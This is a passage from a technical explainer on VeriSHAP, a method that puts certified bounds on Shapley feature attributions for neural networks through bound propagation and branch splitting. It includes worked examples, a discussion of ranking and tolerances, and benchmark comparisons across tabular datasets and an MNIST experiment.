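| | with 2, without 3 | 1/6 | [3, 3] |
| | with 3, without 2 | 1/6 | [0, 0] |
| | without 2 or 3 | 1/3 | [1, 1] |

Before any split, the single branch gives the interval [0, 3] for φ₁. Splitting on feature 2 gives a lower bound of ½·2 + ½·0 = 1 and an upper bound of ½·3 + ½·1 = 2. Splitting both branches on feature 3 makes the lower and upper bounds equal on every branch, and their weighted sum is 2/3 + 3/6 + 0 + 1/3 = 1.5, the exact attribution.

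Different branches can be split to different depths. If we split only the branch with feature 2 on feature 3, that branch contributes exactly 2/3 + 3/6 = 7/6, and the other still contributes between 0 and 1/2. The interval is then about [1.17, 1.67], which is sound and half as wide as [1, 2].

The order of the splits also affects how quickly the interval narrows. Splitting on feature 3 first would have given [0.5, 2.5], twice as wide as the interval from splitting on feature 2 first.

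### Pruning, termination and precision

VeriSHAP repeats the following steps:

1. It selects a batch of branches, by default those that add most to the width of the interval.
2. It splits each one on a free feature.
3. It bounds the network on the new, smaller boxes and updates the weights.
4. In the running totals for the lower and upper bounds, it replaces the contributions of the old branches with those of the new ones.
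5. It discards every new branch whose lower and upper bounds coincide.

Discarding branches this way is called pruning. It loses no information here, because the running totals already include the exact contribution of each pruned branch. VeriSHAP has to keep only the remaining branches in memory.

The process must end because each feature can be split on only once along any path down the tree. For a single attribution there are 2^(n−1) coalitions, so after at most 2^(n−1) − 1 splits every branch contains just one. Each branch's box is then a single point, so every hidden neuron has a single input value, no neuron's range crosses zero, and the bounds equal the true contribution. Boetius, Leue and Sutter proved that CROWN's upper and lower bounds coincide at a single point and converge as a box shrinks towards one. IBP has the same property.

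VeriSHAP can therefore narrow the interval to any desired width δ > 0 in finitely many iterations. Any number in that interval is then within δ of the exact attribution. If the algorithm is stopped earlier, for instance when time runs out, the interval is still sound.

This guarantee has no practical value by itself for large n, since exact enumeration also finishes eventually. In the worst case VeriSHAP does more work than enumeration, because splitting down to N single coalitions involves 2N − 1 boxes, including the larger ones, and bounding a box takes longer than evaluating a coalition. In the table above, VeriSHAP bounds seven boxes to find four marginal contributions. It can be faster than enumeration only if splitting can stop early on many branches or if an interval of nonzero width is good enough.

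Splitting usually tightens the bounds, but with CROWN it can occasionally loosen them, because the rule for choosing slopes is discontinuous. For example, a neuron with an input range of [−1.1, 1] gets a lower line with slope 0 and a lower bound of 0. If a split narrows the range to [−0.9, 1], the slope switches to 1 and the lower bound drops to −0.9. An implementation can guard against this by keeping the original branch's bounds wherever they are tighter, since they hold for both halves. IBP bounds never loosen after a split, because a smaller box always gives intervals inside the old ones.

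### When a branch settles early

By Theorem 3.1, a branch adds nothing to the width of the interval only when its lower and upper bounds coincide. Since both bounds are sound, the marginal contribution must be the same for every coalition in that branch. A branch where the contribution varies, even in a simple way, still has to be split.

For example, m₂ and 1 − m₃ are never negative, so the ReLUs in the copy with feature 1 change nothing, and Δ₁ = 2·m₂ + 1 − m₃ on the entire box. Linear bound propagation reproduces this linear function exactly. The interval for φ₁ still starts at [0, 3], because the contribution ranges from 0 to 3. Even a perfect bounding method would have to split down to all four coalitions to narrow the interval to φ₁ = 1.5, because every branch with a free feature contains at least two different contributions.

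In a linear network f(x) = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b, adding feature i always changes the output by wᵢ(xᵢ − zᵢ), whichever other features are present. With a background dataset, the mean of zᵢ over the rows replaces zᵢ. Because this contribution is constant, linear bound propagation gives the exact attribution without any splitting. Boetius and colleagues prove this as Theorem 3.5. The result depends on terms cancelling between the two copies of the network, so it does not hold for IBP. For f = x₁ + x₂ with the input (1, 1) and an all-zeros baseline, the copies compute 1 + m₂ and m₂. Linear bounds give a difference of exactly 1, whereas IBP subtracts [0, 1] from [1, 2] and gets [0, 2].

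The paper uses the theorem to argue that a network's size matters less than the complexity of the function it computes, since a linear function requires no splitting however many parameters it has. This is correct for a network that is linear as a whole, but VeriSHAP can't necessarily stop when the contribution is linear on a branch. For a ReLU network, it can stop if every neuron stays on the same side of zero across the branch, both with and without feature i, because both copies then compute the same linear function and their difference is constant. Feature 1 fails this test because adding it switches the neurons on.

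VeriSHAP needs to split feature 1 only because it reduces each branch to two numbers, the lowest and highest possible contribution, and discards the linear functions they came from. The weighted average of a linear function is easy to compute exactly by replacing each free mask entry with its weighted average over the branch. That average is (r + 1)/(s + 2), the same factor that appears when a split includes a feature. On the initial branch it is ½, so the average of 2·m₂ + 1 − m₃ is 1 + 1 − ½ = 1.5, which gives φ₁ exactly without splitting.

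Averaging also works when the linear functions are only bounds. For feature 2, the linear functions with a slope of 0.5 were 2·m₁ − 0.5 and 2·m₁ + 0.5. Taking their extremes over the box gave [−0.5, 2.5], while averaging them gives [0.5, 1.5]. The second interval is a third as wide and is enough to prove that feature 2 raises the output. Averaging never gives a wider interval than taking the extremes of the same functions. The published algorithm does not include this step, and how much it would help on larger networks is an open question.

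### Bounding all features at once

Users normally want an attribution for every feature, but running the procedure separately for each one repeats a lot of work because the runs share many coalitions. In the worst case, n separate runs end with n·2^(n−1) branches, each requiring two copies of the network. For 20 features that is about 21 million passes, even though there are only about a million coalitions.

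VeriSHAP therefore uses one set of branches for all features. It divides all 2^n coalitions, including those that contain i, into branches and bounds the value function v on each branch instead of the marginal contribution, so every bound helps with all n attributions. Its Proposition 4.3 combines these bounds using the fact that φᵢ is a weighted average of v over the coalitions with i, minus a weighted average over those without it. Let w be the branch weight from before, computed as if feature i were not among the fixed features, and let [low, high] be the bounds on v.

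| Feature i in the branch | Added to the lower bound on φᵢ | Added to the upper bound on φᵢ |
|---|---|---|
| Included | w · low | w · high |
| Excluded | −w · high | −w · low |
| Free | w · (low − high) | w · (high − low) |

A branch where i is free contains coalitions with i and coalitions without it. The bounds on v allow it to be at its lowest for all coalitions with i and at its highest for all those without it, or the reverse, so their full width loosens both the lower and upper bounds on the attribution.

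VeriSHAP stores one weight per branch, Λ = 1/((s + 1) · C(s, r)), counting every fixed feature, including i if it is fixed. To get w, it multiplies Λ by (s + 1)/r if i is included and by (s + 1)/(s − r) if i is excluded. If i is free, w is Λ. The formula printed in the paper mistakenly gives branches where i is free the weight meant for branches that include i, which requires dividing by zero on the initial branch, where r = 0. The proof in the appendix correctly uses Λ.

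Applied to the running example with IBP, the shared version produces the following intervals.

| Stage | φ₁ | φ₂ | φ₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | [−3, 3] | [−3, 3] | [−3, 3] |
| After splitting on feature 1 | [0, 3] | [−1.5, 1.5] | [−1.5, 1.5] |
| After splitting on feature 2 | [1, 2] | [0.5, 1.5] | [−0.5, 0.5] |
| After splitting on feature 3 | 1.5 | 1 | −0.5 |

The initial interval is the trivial one, since v lies in [0, 3]. All four coalitions without feature 1 have a value of 0, so VeriSHAP can prune their branch right after splitting on feature 1. The remaining splits apply only to the coalitions with feature 1. Five branches are enough to determine all three attributions, while there are eight coalitions in total.

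For example, the entry for φ₂ after the split on feature 2 combines bounds from two branches. The value function v is in [2, 3] on the branch that includes features 1 and 2, and in [0, 1] on the branch that includes feature 1 and excludes feature 2. Each branch fixes one feature other than feature 2 and has a weight of ½. The pruned branch contributes nothing because v is constant there. The lower bound is ½·2 − ½·1 = 0.5 and the upper bound is ½·3 − ½·0 = 1.5.

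Shared bounding loses the cancellation between the two copies of the network. For f = x₁ + x₂ with the input (1, 1) and an all-zeros baseline, separate bounding with linear functions gave exactly 1 for feature 1 before any splitting. Shared bounding uses only the range of v, which is [0, 2], so it starts with [−2, 2]. Splitting on feature 1 tightens this to [0, 2]. The remaining width comes from feature 2, which changes v but doesn't affect feature 1's contribution.

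With shared bounding, an attribution becomes exact only when v is constant on every branch. In a linear network where every feature matters, v varies on any branch that still has a free feature, so the shared version has to go through all 2^n coalitions. The theorem on linear models therefore applies to separate bounding but not to the shared algorithm that the paper presents as VeriSHAP.

An example in sen-uni-kn's *VeriSHAP*, the paper's code repository, shows the difference. It explains the output of ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃) for the input (1, 2, 3) relative to a baseline of zeros. The network is linear over the whole box, with attributions of 1, 4 and 9, so separate linear bounds would be exact immediately. The example instead calls a function that bounds all the features together, so by the formula above, all three intervals start at [−14, 14]. According to a comment in the code, users should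 expect convergence "over iterations".

Sharing loosens the bounds much less with IBP than with linear methods such as CROWN-IBP, the default. IBP bounds the two copies independently even in the separate version, so shared bounding gives the same interval once the branch has also been split on feature i. Boetius and colleagues compare several bounding methods and splitting rules but do not compare separate with shared bounding. Separate bounding might be better for a nearly linear network, or for someone who needs only one feature's attribution. Averaging the linear functions, as described above, would also recover the lost cancellation. For x₁ + x₂, the average of v is 1.5 with feature 1 and 0.5 without it, so the difference is exactly 1.

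Despite these limits, the shared version can finish long before it has visited every coalition. In the main image experiment, VeriSHAP found the exact attributions for a handwritten digit divided into 64 blocks, which has about 1.8 × 10^19 coalitions. It took 512 iterations of at most 4,096 splits, or at most 2.1 million splits in total. VeriSHAP pruned every branch because its bounds coincided, and none because it had reached a single coalition. The paper explains that CROWN-IBP detected that the value function was constant across many coalitions, and refers to the theorem on linear models. The shared version needed this constancy to stop early, since linearity alone would not have been enough.

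The choice of baseline probably helped. Black pixels in such images usually have the value zero, the same as the baseline, so a block without ink looks the same whether or not it belongs to the coalition. If 21 of the 64 blocks contained ink, there would be only 2^21 different network inputs, also about 2.1 million. VeriSHAP may therefore have come close to enumerating all the different inputs. The paper does not give the number of blocks with ink, so the match could be a coincidence. Even so, the result is only weak evidence that VeriSHAP would finish as quickly on an image where all 64 blocks differ from the baseline.

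### The earlier method for probabilities

Boetius, Leue and Sutter designed their earlier algorithm for questions such as how likely a network is to approve a loan for an applicant drawn from a given population. One application is a fairness test that requires a disadvantaged group's approval rate to be at least 80% of an advantaged group's. The algorithm divides the space of possible applicants into boxes and bounds the network's output on each. If the bounds prove that the network approves everyone in a box, the algorithm adds the box's probability to the lower bound on the approval rate. If they prove that the network rejects everyone in the box, it subtracts that probability from the upper bound, which starts at 1. The algorithm splits the boxes that remain undecided.

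In a case study on robustness with a five-input aircraft control network, this took 21 seconds on average, compared with 33 minutes for an earlier method on more powerful hardware. The speedup came from replacing slow exact solvers with fast bound propagation and many simple splits, which VeriSHAP also uses.

Turning output bounds into Shapley bounds is straightforward because the Shapley weights are positive and sum to 1. They therefore form a probability distribution over coalitions, where the weight of a branch is its probability and an attribution is the expected marginal contribution.

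Because VeriSHAP bounds an expected value instead of a probability, each branch contributes whatever interval it has, and the attribution bounds can become narrow while every branch is still open. In the digit experiment, the bounds were already tight before VeriSHAP pruned its first branch. In the earlier algorithm, an undecided box adds its entire probability to the gap between the bounds, however close the network's output is to being settled.

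On the other hand, a box is easier to settle in the earlier algorithm, because only the sign of a quantity has to be certain. Feature 1's initial interval of [0, 3] proves without any splitting that the feature never lowers the output of the three-feature network, so the probability that it does is exactly zero. VeriSHAP needed every split in the table to find the feature's average effect of 1.5.

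## Deciding how tight the bounds must be

Many questions about an attribution don't require its exact value. In the running example, one split put feature 1's attribution in [1, 2], which proves that the feature raises the output. Finding the exact value of 1.5 took two more splits. Because the intervals are sound at every stage, a user can stop splitting as soon as the intervals are narrow enough. The width needed depends on whether the user wants to know an attribution's sign, size or rank.

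### Signs and thresholds

An interval [L, U] proves that a feature raises the output on average if L is above zero, and that it lowers the output if U is below zero. An interval with half-range h is 2h wide and contains the exact attribution φ, so it must exclude zero if |φ| exceeds 2h.

Feature 3 has an attribution of −0.5, so any sound interval with a half-range below 0.25 proves that the feature lowers the output. This limit covers the worst case, where the exact value lies at the lower end of the interval, as in [−0.5, 0]. If the exact value is at the midpoint, any half-range below 0.5 is enough. Even an interval as wide as [−2, −0.1] proves the sign, but a user who doesn't know φ can't count on the interval being placed so favorably.

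The same reasoning works for thresholds other than zero. Suppose a lender tells applicants about every feature that accounts for more than 5% of their score. If a feature's attribution is more than 2h away from 5%, its interval is certain to show whether the attribution is above or below 5%.

If an attribution is exactly zero, its interval contains zero however narrow it gets, so a search for the sign would run until it reached the exact value. With a tolerance τ, the search can stop once the whole interval lies within [−τ, τ], which proves that the attribution is negligible. For an attribution of zero, this is certain to happen once h is at most τ/2.

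### Magnitudes and the 10% target

A half-range of 10%, the looser of the two main VeriSHAP targets, can be too wide for reporting an attribution's size, because it is a percentage of the whole output, which is divided among all the features. If the attributions of 60 features sum to the output, their mean is about 1.7% of it, so the possible error is six times the mean attribution.

A half-range of 10% of the output guarantees the sign only for attributions larger than 20% of the output. If no attribution is negative, at most four features can be that large. A half-range of 1% guarantees the sign for attributions above 2%, which is still more than the mean. For a feature of average size, the sign is guaranteed only if there are fewer than five features at the 10% target, or fewer than 50 at the 1% target.

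Sonar, the largest tabular problem in the VeriSHAP paper, has 60 features, and the bounds reached 10% but not 1% within the time limit. Bounds of 10% could identify a dominant feature if there was one, but they may not determine the signs of most others. They can be more informative when attributions have mixed signs, because large positive and negative values partly cancel in the total.

Features with small attributions don't automatically get narrower intervals. In the shared version of VeriSHAP, a loose bound on the value function widens the intervals of all features. In the image experiment below, Boetius and colleagues found that even the narrowest interval was almost as wide as the widest.

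Setting the tolerance relative to the output can also be misleading, because attributions sum to the output minus the baseline's output, which may be small. If the network gives 2.0 for the explained input and 1.9 for the baseline, the attributions sum to 0.1. A half-range of 10% of the output would be 0.2, twice that sum. Setting the tolerance relative to the difference avoids this, but the difference can also be close to zero when large attributions cancel. If the output has meaningful units, such as a probability or a price, an absolute tolerance is easier to interpret.

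### Ranking features whose intervals overlap

If two intervals don't overlap, the attribution in the higher interval is larger. An interval with half-range h can extend up to 2h from the exact value, so two intervals are certain to be separate only if their exact attributions differ by more than 4h. If h is 10% of the output, the attributions must differ by more than 40% of the output.

Such gaps become rarer as the number of features grows. Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, studied how many top positions in a ranking stay reliable over repeated runs of a randomised explainer. In synthetic tests with true importances between 0 and 0.4, this number fell as they added features, because the values moved closer together. Certified intervals become harder to separate for the same reason. If 60 attributions were evenly spaced between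 0 and 3.3% of the output, neighbours would be about 0.06% apart, and separating them all could require a half-range of 0.014%.

However, overlapping intervals need not leave the order open. Both attributions depend on the same value function, which separate intervals ignore. The difference between them has its own formula:

φᵢ − φⱼ = Σ μ(|S|) · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j})], with μ(k) = k!(n − k − 2)!/(n − 1)!

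The sum runs over all coalitions S that contain neither i nor j. Jia, Dao and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value*, used this formula to put a value on training data. Si and Pei (2024), in *Counterfactual Explanation of Shapley Value in Data Coalitions*, give a derivation, which in the notation used here runs as follows:

1. In the formula for φᵢ, pair each S with S ∪ {j}. Together they contribute λ(|S|) · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)] + λ(|S| + 1) · [v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {j})].
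2. The formula for φⱼ has the same terms with i and j swapped.
3. Subtracting cancels v(S) and v(S ∪ {i, j}). What remains is [λ(|S|) + λ(|S| + 1)] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j})].
4. Adding the weights gives λ(k) + λ(k + 1) = k!(n − k − 2)! · [(n − k − 1) + (k + 1)]/n!, which equals μ(k).

These are the Shapley weights for n − 1 features, so they are positive and sum to 1. Branches therefore work as before, with v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) in place of the marginal contribution. The formula for the branch weight stays the same, except that neither i nor j counts as a fixed feature.

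To compare features 1 and 2 of the running example, the two copies of the network compute:

- with feature 1 and without feature 2: 2·ReLU(0) + ReLU(1 − m₃), which lies in [0, 1]
- with feature 2 and without feature 1: 2·ReLU(0) + ReLU(−m₃), which is always 0

One IBP propagation thus puts φ₁ − φ₂ in [0, 1]. The separate IBP intervals, [0, 3] and [−1, 3], overlap almost completely, and yet feature 1's attribution cannot be the smaller one. The other pairs also gain from direct bounding:

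| Difference | From separate IBP intervals | Bounded directly with IBP | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| φ₁ − φ₂ | [−3, 4] | [0, 1] | 0.5 |
| φ₁ − φ₃ | [−2, 6] | [1, 3] | 2 |
| φ₂ − φ₃ | [−3, 6] | [0, 3] | 1.5 |

Without any splitting, these bounds prove that φ₁ ≥ φ₂ ≥ φ₃ and that φ₁ > φ₃. Ruling out a tie between features 1 and 2 takes one split on feature 3, which shows that φ₁ − φ₂ is exactly 0.5. A network with 60 features has 1,770 pairs of features, but proving a full ranking takes only the 59 comparisons between features adjacent in that ranking.

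VeriSHAP does not bound pairwise differences, although they follow directly from the Shapley formula. Its shared branches already contain the necessary bounds on v, so bounding the differences would take no new propagation. A branch that includes both i and j, or excludes both, does not affect φᵢ − φⱼ, however loose its bounds are. For example, after the shared version had split on features 1 and 2, their attribution intervals were [1, 2] and [0.5, 1.5]. The branch with both features does not affect the difference, and v is 0 on all coalitions without feature 1. Only the branch with feature 1 but not feature 2 remains. There v lies in [0, 1], so φ₁ − φ₂ also lies in [0, 1].

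Direct bounding still has the dependency problem. For f = x₁ + x₂ + 10x₃, with an input of ones and a baseline of zeros, features 1 and 2 both have attribution 1. IBP bounds their difference by [−10, 10] because the term 10·m₃ appears in both copies, whereas linear bound propagation gives exactly 0.

Sampling methods benefit from direct comparison for a similar reason. Si and Pei note that estimating two attributions separately introduces an independent error in each. Kolpaczki, Nielen and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Antithetic Sampling for Top-k Shapley Identification*, break down the variance of the difference between two sampled contributions:

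variance of difference = variance for i + variance for j − 2 · covariance

Evaluating both features on the same coalitions tends to increase the covariance between their contributions, which makes their order easier to determine even if neither estimate becomes more accurate.

If two values are exactly equal, tighter bounds will never rank one above the other, just as they will never give a sign to a value of exactly zero. *IchiBan*, an algorithm from *Banzhaf Values for Facts in Query Answering* (2023), ranks database entries by their Banzhaf values, which resemble Shapley values but weight all coalitions equally. It narrows guaranteed intervals around these values until the intervals separate or shrink to the same value. It can also stop earlier and rank the entries by the midpoints of their intervals.

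Ranking features by midpoint limits how serious a mistake can be. If a user selects the k features with the highest midpoints and no half-range exceeds h, no feature outside the selection can have an attribution more than 2h above one inside it. With a half-range of 1% of the output, the selection can be wrong only about features whose attributions differ by at most 2% of the output. SHAP@K, a sampling method that Kolpaczki and colleagues describe, stops at a similar tolerance, but it uses confidence intervals, so its guarantee holds only with a chosen probability.

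A user may also want to compare two outputs, for example to see why a network scored an image higher as a "2" than as a "4". Shapley values are linear in the value function, which *Tractability Frontiers of the Shapley Value for Aggregate Conjunctive Queries* (2025) lists as a basic property. The difference between a feature's attributions for the two scores therefore equals its attribution for the difference between the scores, and the user can bound that attribution directly.

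*On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2018) explains how to bound the difference between two scores with IBP by folding the subtraction into the last layer. If the scores are 2h₁ and h₁ for a hidden neuron h₁ in [0, 1], subtracting their intervals gives [−1, 2], while folding gives h₁, whose interval is [0, 1]. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) still uses this step. Folding does not help when comparing two features for a single output, because the two copies of the network have separate hidden neurons.

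### Using the known total

Efficiency can tighten an interval without any further splitting. The total T = v(all features) − v(no features) takes only two coalition evaluations, and subtracting the bounds on all the other attributions from it leaves bounds on φᵢ:

T − Σ Uⱼ ≤ φᵢ ≤ T − Σ Lⱼ, summed over every j other than i

In the running example, T is 2. Splitting on feature 2 put φ₁ in [1, 2], and feature 3's marginal contributions are all 0 or −1, so φ₃ lies in [−1, 0]. So φ₂ is at least 2 − 2 − 0 = 0 and at most 2 − 1 + 1 = 2. This shrinks the IBP interval of [−1, 3] to [0, 2] and rules out a negative attribution for feature 2.

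The new interval is as wide as all the other features' intervals combined. It is most useful when one interval is much looser than the rest, or when a user has bounded every feature but one. It rarely helps when all the intervals are about equally wide, as in VeriSHAP's image experiment. With 60 such features, the new interval is about 59 times as wide as each of the others. In the running example, it would not have improved any of the shared version's intervals at any stage.

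The total is more useful in combination with pairwise differences. Adding up φᵢ − φⱼ over all the other features gives n·φᵢ − T, so

φᵢ = (T + Σ (φᵢ − φⱼ))/n

Inserting the direct IBP bounds from the earlier table narrows all three intervals:

| Feature | Separate IBP interval | From differences and total | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | [0, 3] | [1, 2] | 1.5 |
| 2 | [−1, 3] | [0.33, 1.67] | 1 |
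| 3 | [−3, 2] | [−1.33, 0.33] | −0.5 |

Before any split, this proves that features 1 and 2 both raise the output. Jia and colleagues use the same principle for sampling. They estimate the pairwise differences, then look for values that match both those differences and the total. For N data points, the number of evaluations grows as N(log N)², compared with N² log N for sampling random orderings.

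Like the pairwise bounds, these uses of the total follow from the definitions but are not part of VeriSHAP. How much they would help on a real network is unknown, and bounding all 1,770 differences among 60 features would take a lot of computation that VeriSHAP could instead use for splitting.

### The handwritten digit with 64 regions

The main image experiment by Boetius and colleagues shows how intervals narrow on a larger problem. They trained a small convolutional network on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, to 98.6% test accuracy. They then explained its score for "4" on an image of a "2", using an 8×8 grid of pixel blocks as features and the all-zeros baseline.

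The initial bounds were too loose to be informative. After 120 iterations (25 seconds), they showed which regions appeared to raise or lower the score. After 512 iterations (34 seconds), they were exact.

The paper's images show the midpoint of each interval as hue and the half-range as lightness. A visible pattern doesn't prove the signs of the attributions, because a region can have a clearly positive midpoint while its interval includes zero. Someone who wants certified signs would have to check each region's lower and upper bounds.

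Stopping when the pattern became visible, after 120 iterations, would have saved only nine seconds. Those 120 iterations took 25 seconds and the remaining 392 took nine, probably because much of the early time went into start-up work such as compiling the code for the GPU.

At most about 2 million splits were enough for the 2^64 coalitions because the value function was constant over many of them. Regions without ink probably helped. They match the baseline, so adding one to a coalition never changes the value. Such a region therefore has zero attribution (the null player property), and removing it doesn't change any other attribution.

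Bound propagation handles regions that equal the baseline without special treatment. If a region's pixels are zero in both the image and the baseline, m·0 + (1 − m)·0 is zero for every mask entry m, so leaving m undecided does not widen the bounds. VeriSHAP's default rule for choosing splits favours regions where the output could change fastest with the mask entry. That rate is zero for a region equal to the baseline, so the rule ranks it below any region with a nonzero rate.

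With a background dataset, a feature drops out in this way only if every row has the same value for it as the explained input, which is much less common. Even a different single baseline can make the problem harder. When Boetius and colleagues replaced the zeros with the average training image, VeriSHAP reached a time limit of 900 seconds on the same digit. The average image is grey wherever some of the training digits have ink, so more of the regions differ from it.

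## Choosing settings and recognising cases that stay loose

VeriSHAP has three main settings: the bound propagation method, the order in which it splits branches, and the rule for choosing which feature to split on. A poor choice makes the intervals narrow more slowly, but they remain sound.

Boetius and colleagues compared the options on six tabular datasets, changing one setting at a time. For each dataset, they explained the first test input using 100 background rows and stopped after 400 seconds. With only one input per dataset, differences of a second or two mean little, and even large ones may not carry over to other inputs. On Steel, a dataset of steel plate faults, the first test input took 86 seconds to reach a half-range of 10%, while the median over ten inputs in the paper's main comparison was 37 seconds.

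### Propagation method

The table gives the seconds needed to reach a half-range of 10%, then the seconds needed to reach the exact values. A dash means VeriSHAP ran out of time.

| Dataset (features) | IBP | CROWN-IBP | α-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| German (20) | 12 / 14 | 16 / 20 | 18 / 22 |
| Mushroom (22) | 15 / 19 | 16 / 25 | 19 / 28 |
| Default (23) | 92 / 92 | 132 / 132 | 138 / 138 |
| Auto (25) | 74 / 257 | 52 / 315 | 68 / 317 |
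| Steel (27) | – / – | 86 / – | 114 / – |
| Sonar (60) | – / – | 13 / – | 16 / – |

IBP reached exact values fastest on all four datasets where any method found them. On Steel and Sonar, however, its half-range never fell to 10%. When time ran out on Sonar, the half-range was 28.77% with IBP, 1.13% with CROWN-IBP and 1.37% with α-CROWN. On Steel, the half-ranges were 17.70%, 1.52% and 1.95%, respectively.

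α-CROWN's slower steps meant that it processed fewer branches in the same time, so its final intervals were slightly wider than those from CROWN-IBP. Plain CROWN, which ran out of memory, is not in the table. Smaller batches might make it usable, but each step would then cover fewer branches.

### Order of branches

By default, VeriSHAP starts with the branches that add most to the width of the interval (largest-first). The alternative, smallest-first, starts with those that add least, because VeriSHAP may soon be able to prune them and free their memory.

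On Auto, largest-first reached 10% in 52 seconds and the exact values in 315. Smallest-first took 190 seconds to reach 10%, but it had the exact values by then too. It also reached the exact values sooner on German, Mushroom and Default. Its intervals stayed wide until almost the end, so a run stopped early would be of little use. On Steel, it never reached 10%.

The order should not affect how many splits the exact values require. Whether VeriSHAP prunes a branch, and which feature it splits on, depends only on that branch, so both orders eventually produce the same branches. The difference in time must therefore have another cause, possibly that smallest-first keeps fewer branches waiting, which makes the queue faster to manage. Boetius and colleagues leave finding the cause to future work.

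On Sonar, both orders reached 10% in 13 seconds. VeriSHAP splits every waiting branch in each batch until more than 4,096 are waiting, so the order makes no difference before then. The Sonar runs may have reached 10% before that point or soon after it.

### Choice of feature

The simplest rule splits on features in a fixed order. The default rule, called smears, uses IBP to bound how fast the output changes with each free mask entry, then splits on the feature with the largest bound.

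In the three-feature network, v = 2·ReLU(m₁ + m₂ − 1) + ReLU(m₁ − m₃). Both neurons can cross zero, so the slope of each ReLU can be anything from 0 to 1. The absolute rate of change of v is therefore at most 2 + 1 = 3 for m₁, 2 for m₂ and 1 for m₃. Smears splits on feature 1 first and then on feature 2. That order needed five branches in the earlier example of shared bounding, while a fixed order of 3, 2, 1 would need seven.

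Strong branching tries every split before choosing one. For each free feature, it bounds both halves of the branch and records the wider of the two intervals. It then splits on the feature for which this interval is narrowest. A branch with 60 free features requires 120 trial bounds per split. A version that uses IBP for the trials needs less computation.

The next table again gives the seconds to 10% and to exact values.

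| Dataset | Fixed order | Smears | Strong branching, IBP trials | Strong branching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 15 / 18 | 16 / 20 | 16 / 21 | 19 / 28 |
| Mushroom | 25 / 34 | 16 / 26 | 34 / 48 | 50 / 77 |
| Default | 111 / 111 | 133 / 133 | – / – | – / – |
| Auto | 132 / 289 | 52 / 314 | – / – | – / – |
| Steel | – / – | 87 / – | – / – | – / – |
| Sonar | – / – | 13 / – | – / – | – / – |

Smears was the only rule that reached 10% on Steel and Sonar. Both forms of strong branching ran out of time on every dataset with more than 22 features. Boetius and colleagues had found strong branching with IBP trials to be the best rule in practice in their earlier algorithm for probabilities, but those benchmarks had at most eight input variables, so each split needed far fewer trials.

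### Settings for exact values and for early bounds

Exact values were usually faster to compute when each step needed less computation. IBP, smallest-first and the fixed order were each faster than the default setting on the Default and Auto datasets. The main exception was Mushroom, where the fixed order took 34 seconds and smears took 26. Boetius and colleagues did not test the three options together, so their combined time saving is unknown.

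On the larger problems, more computation per step improved the early bounds, up to a point. CROWN-IBP and smears were worth the extra computation, but α-CROWN and strong branching were not.

This may be because the two goals depend on different branches. Early in the search, each branch contains a huge number of coalitions, and a better method can make the bounds much narrower. A search for exact values spends most of its time on small branches, where even IBP is nearly exact and a slower method saves few splits. Counting the branches each method needs would test this explanation, but the paper's comparison gives only times and final half-ranges.

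If the explanation is right, a mixed strategy could work well: CROWN-IBP on large branches and IBP on small ones.

### Predicting the difficulty

The first bounds give a good indication of how hard a problem will be. In the shared version of VeriSHAP, the initial half-range is the width of the first bounds on the value function, so computing it takes one set of bounds per background row.

Boetius and colleagues compared this half-range, relative to the output, with the number of branches that VeriSHAP needed to reach 10% on their tabular networks. The correlation between the logarithms of the two quantities was 0.956. The relationship is therefore close to a power law:

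number of branches ≈ a · (initial half-range)^b

A user could estimate the constants a and b from a few completed runs, then multiply the predicted number of branches by the time per branch. The prediction would be rough, because a correlation of 0.956 leaves about 9% of the variance in the logarithm unexplained. If branch counts typically differed from their average by a factor of 30, predictions would typically be off by a factor of 2.7. That is accurate enough to distinguish a run of a few minutes from one of several days.

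The correlation provides little evidence about the hardest cases, because a run that never reaches 10% has no branch count to compare. It also applies only to the 10% target, and tighter bounds can take much longer. Sonar reached 10% in 13 seconds but was still at 1.13% after 400 seconds.

The initial half-range also depends on the propagation method. In the three-feature network, it is 150% of the output with IBP and 300% with CROWN-IBP under CROWN's slope rule. Each prediction should therefore use figures from only one method.

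A large initial half-range can have several causes, and they call for different responses:

- The value function may really vary a lot between coalitions. Only splitting, or a change to the problem, will help.
- The propagation may be loose. Evaluating a few thousand random coalitions gives a rough idea of the true range, and if the bounds are far wider, another propagation method may help.
- The output may be close to zero, which makes any percentage of it a very narrow target. An absolute tolerance may then be more sensible.

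### Datasets that stayed loose

In the main comparison, VeriSHAP did not find tight bounds within 600 seconds for three datasets: HepatitisC, LungCancer and Online News. Neither the number of features nor the size of the network explains this.

| Dataset | Features | Neurons per hidden layer | Test accuracy | Tight bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HepatitisC | 28 | 8, 8 | 25% | No |
| BreastCancer | 30 | 32, 32 | 97% | Yes |
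| Annealing | 38 | 32, 32 | 99% | Yes |
| LungCancer | 56 | 4, 4 | 57% | No |
| Online News | 58 | 64, 64 | 66% | No |
| Sonar | 60 | 32, 32 | 100% | Yes |

The LungCancer network has only eight hidden neurons, while the Sonar network has 64 hidden neurons and more features. The three failures do have the lowest test accuracies of the paper's tabular classifiers. Boetius and colleagues do not discuss this pattern, and with three cases it could be a coincidence.

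One possible reason is that a classifier that has learned little often gives scores close to zero, so an interval that is narrow in absolute terms can still be wide as a percentage of the score. In such a case, a user could check the absolute width before concluding that the bounds are useless.

On Default, a dataset about credit card debt, VeriSHAP did find the exact values. But whichever settings it used, the half-range didn't fall to 10% until about when it found them, so stopping early would have saved almost no time. The Default network has three hidden layers of 64 neurons and is the largest of the main tabular networks, so loose propagation through the extra layer may be part of the reason.

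### Activation functions and network size

Boetius and colleagues also trained four kinds of network on Mushroom, a dataset with 22 features. The first three have a single hidden layer of eight neurons and differ only in their activation function. The fourth is a ReLU network with three layers of 22 neurons and residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. The table gives runtimes in seconds.

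| Network | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 17 | 20 | 24 | 25 |
| tanh | 19 | 37 | 61 | 670 |
| Swish | 18 | 35 | 56 | 70 |
| Residual | 72 | 135 | 188 | 199 |

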